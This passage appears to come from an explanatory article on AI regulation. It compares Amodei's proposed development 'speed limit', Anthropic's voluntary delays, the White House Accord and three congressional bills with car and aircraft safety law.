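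The waiting period would also give evaluators time to look for problems. The AI Security Institute's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that 14 days might be enough to find some dangers. A study as long as METR's would fit into 90 days but not 60.

Companies could get around the rule if legislators wrote it carelessly. A developer might split one large improvement across several models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the one before. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem when Boeing got a substantially changed aircraft approved as an amendment to a 1967 design. Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and also better at research.

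Car and aviation regulation has no similar rule, because cars and aircraft do not help design their successors. The name "speed limit" is also a little misleading, since a road speed limit restricts the driver, while this rule would restrict the manufacturer.

### Limits on the pace of the whole industry

Under the last principle, the government would block companies from training or deploying models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

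The nearest counterpart is the FAA's limit on 737 MAX production, which the agency raised as Boeing's quality improved. Both measures let a company grow only as fast as it becomes safer. But the FAA acted after an accident involving one of Boeing's planes, and it limited only how many copies of an approved aircraft Boeing could build. Amodei wants to limit how quickly an entire industry can make its products more capable before a disaster has happened, which no car or aircraft authority does.

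Regulators would also struggle to decide when a model had reached a threshold. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan's figures on Claude Sonnet, published four days after the essay, show that this metric can't be enough, because later training can make a model much more capable than its early text prediction suggests. A regulator would need to measure finished models too, and keep replacing the tests as models mastered them.

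Such a rule would not obviously favor Anthropic. The leading company would reach each threshold first and might have to stop there while competitors caught up. But a company that had spent heavily on safety research could meet the conditions sooner. Legislators could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to share safety methods that do not reveal how to build a more capable model.

### What Anthropic says it has done itself

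Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security. The wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei describes these voluntary steps as experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently.

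The company also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said the company would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment with human intentions. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead over China. But the company can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produced the gains in Claude Sonnet, so it probably loses less than six weeks of progress.

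According to Parekh, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, often with help from its models. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. That pause may cost the company more than the waiting period, since it affects what customers can buy.

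All this is Anthropic's own account. Outsiders can't easily check, for example, whether anyone uses a new model for forbidden research on the tenth day, but embedded evaluators could. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to Ortutay. One day's trading is poor evidence of what a delay will cost, but it weakens the idea that shareholders would never tolerate one.

Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such measures, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become more interested in it. He accepts that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are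 "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks of AI very small. The complaint is fair, and it matters for the law because if good engineering can't make a model safe enough, the government will need to use the power to stop training much more often than Amodei seems to expect.

### The White House Accord

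The federal government was still relying on voluntary commitments in early December. AI companies and President Trump had signed them on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes.

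Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until the standards are issued, an auditor can mostly check whether a company follows its own procedures, however weak they are.

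Under the accord, nobody can block a model, and no company needs approval before releasing one. Like American car regulation, the accord leaves the main responsibility with the manufacturer, but it has no compulsory standards or recall power like NHTSA's.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for binding rules, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

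| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block | The government | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
| Approval before release | No | Yes | No general license, but the government tests models first and can refuse |
| Closer to | American cars | Aircraft | Aircraft |

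The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would let the government block a dangerous model, much as the government can order a car recall, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. In that respect it would be looser than U.S. car law, though carmakers don't have to submit to outside testers.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to aircraft certification because it would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. If so, the administration's position has changed considerably since its June order, which explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

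Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it has the most in common with Amodei's principles. Models would have to meet government standards, and officials would test them before a company used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would also get powers that go beyond anything in car or aircraft law. It could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grew or the resources used to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

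None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This differs from one of his own examples, the 1966 car safety act, which generally forbids states to set a different standard for anything a federal standard covers, so that a carmaker can sell the same model nationwide. Companies would find one AI law easier to follow than many, but Congress may take years to correct a weak federal law, and until it does, the states may be the only governments able to respond to a new danger.

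Amodei's position on lawsuits is closer to car law. He wants companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. The 1966 act likewise doesn't let a carmaker escape liability just by meeting the standards. Sacks would rely on lawsuits instead of approval, while Amodei wants both. The SAFE AI Act may go further than either, since it would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

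### The prospects of passage

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) goes too far in reporting that Amodei's proposals have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Two of the three proposals in Congress appeared in the same week as Amodei's essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day as his, calling for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI should become.

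Passing a law is much harder. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said they will make AI "a top priority". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

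So far there is little sign of that support. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who helped lead the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. A law on testing and incident reports seems more likely to attract Republicans than one that lets officials limit the pace of development, because the administration has worried all year about losing the lead to China.

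Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, its rules might come late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed it in March 2027, companies would not have to follow most of it until September 2028. By comparison, less than eight months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Amodei's November essay.
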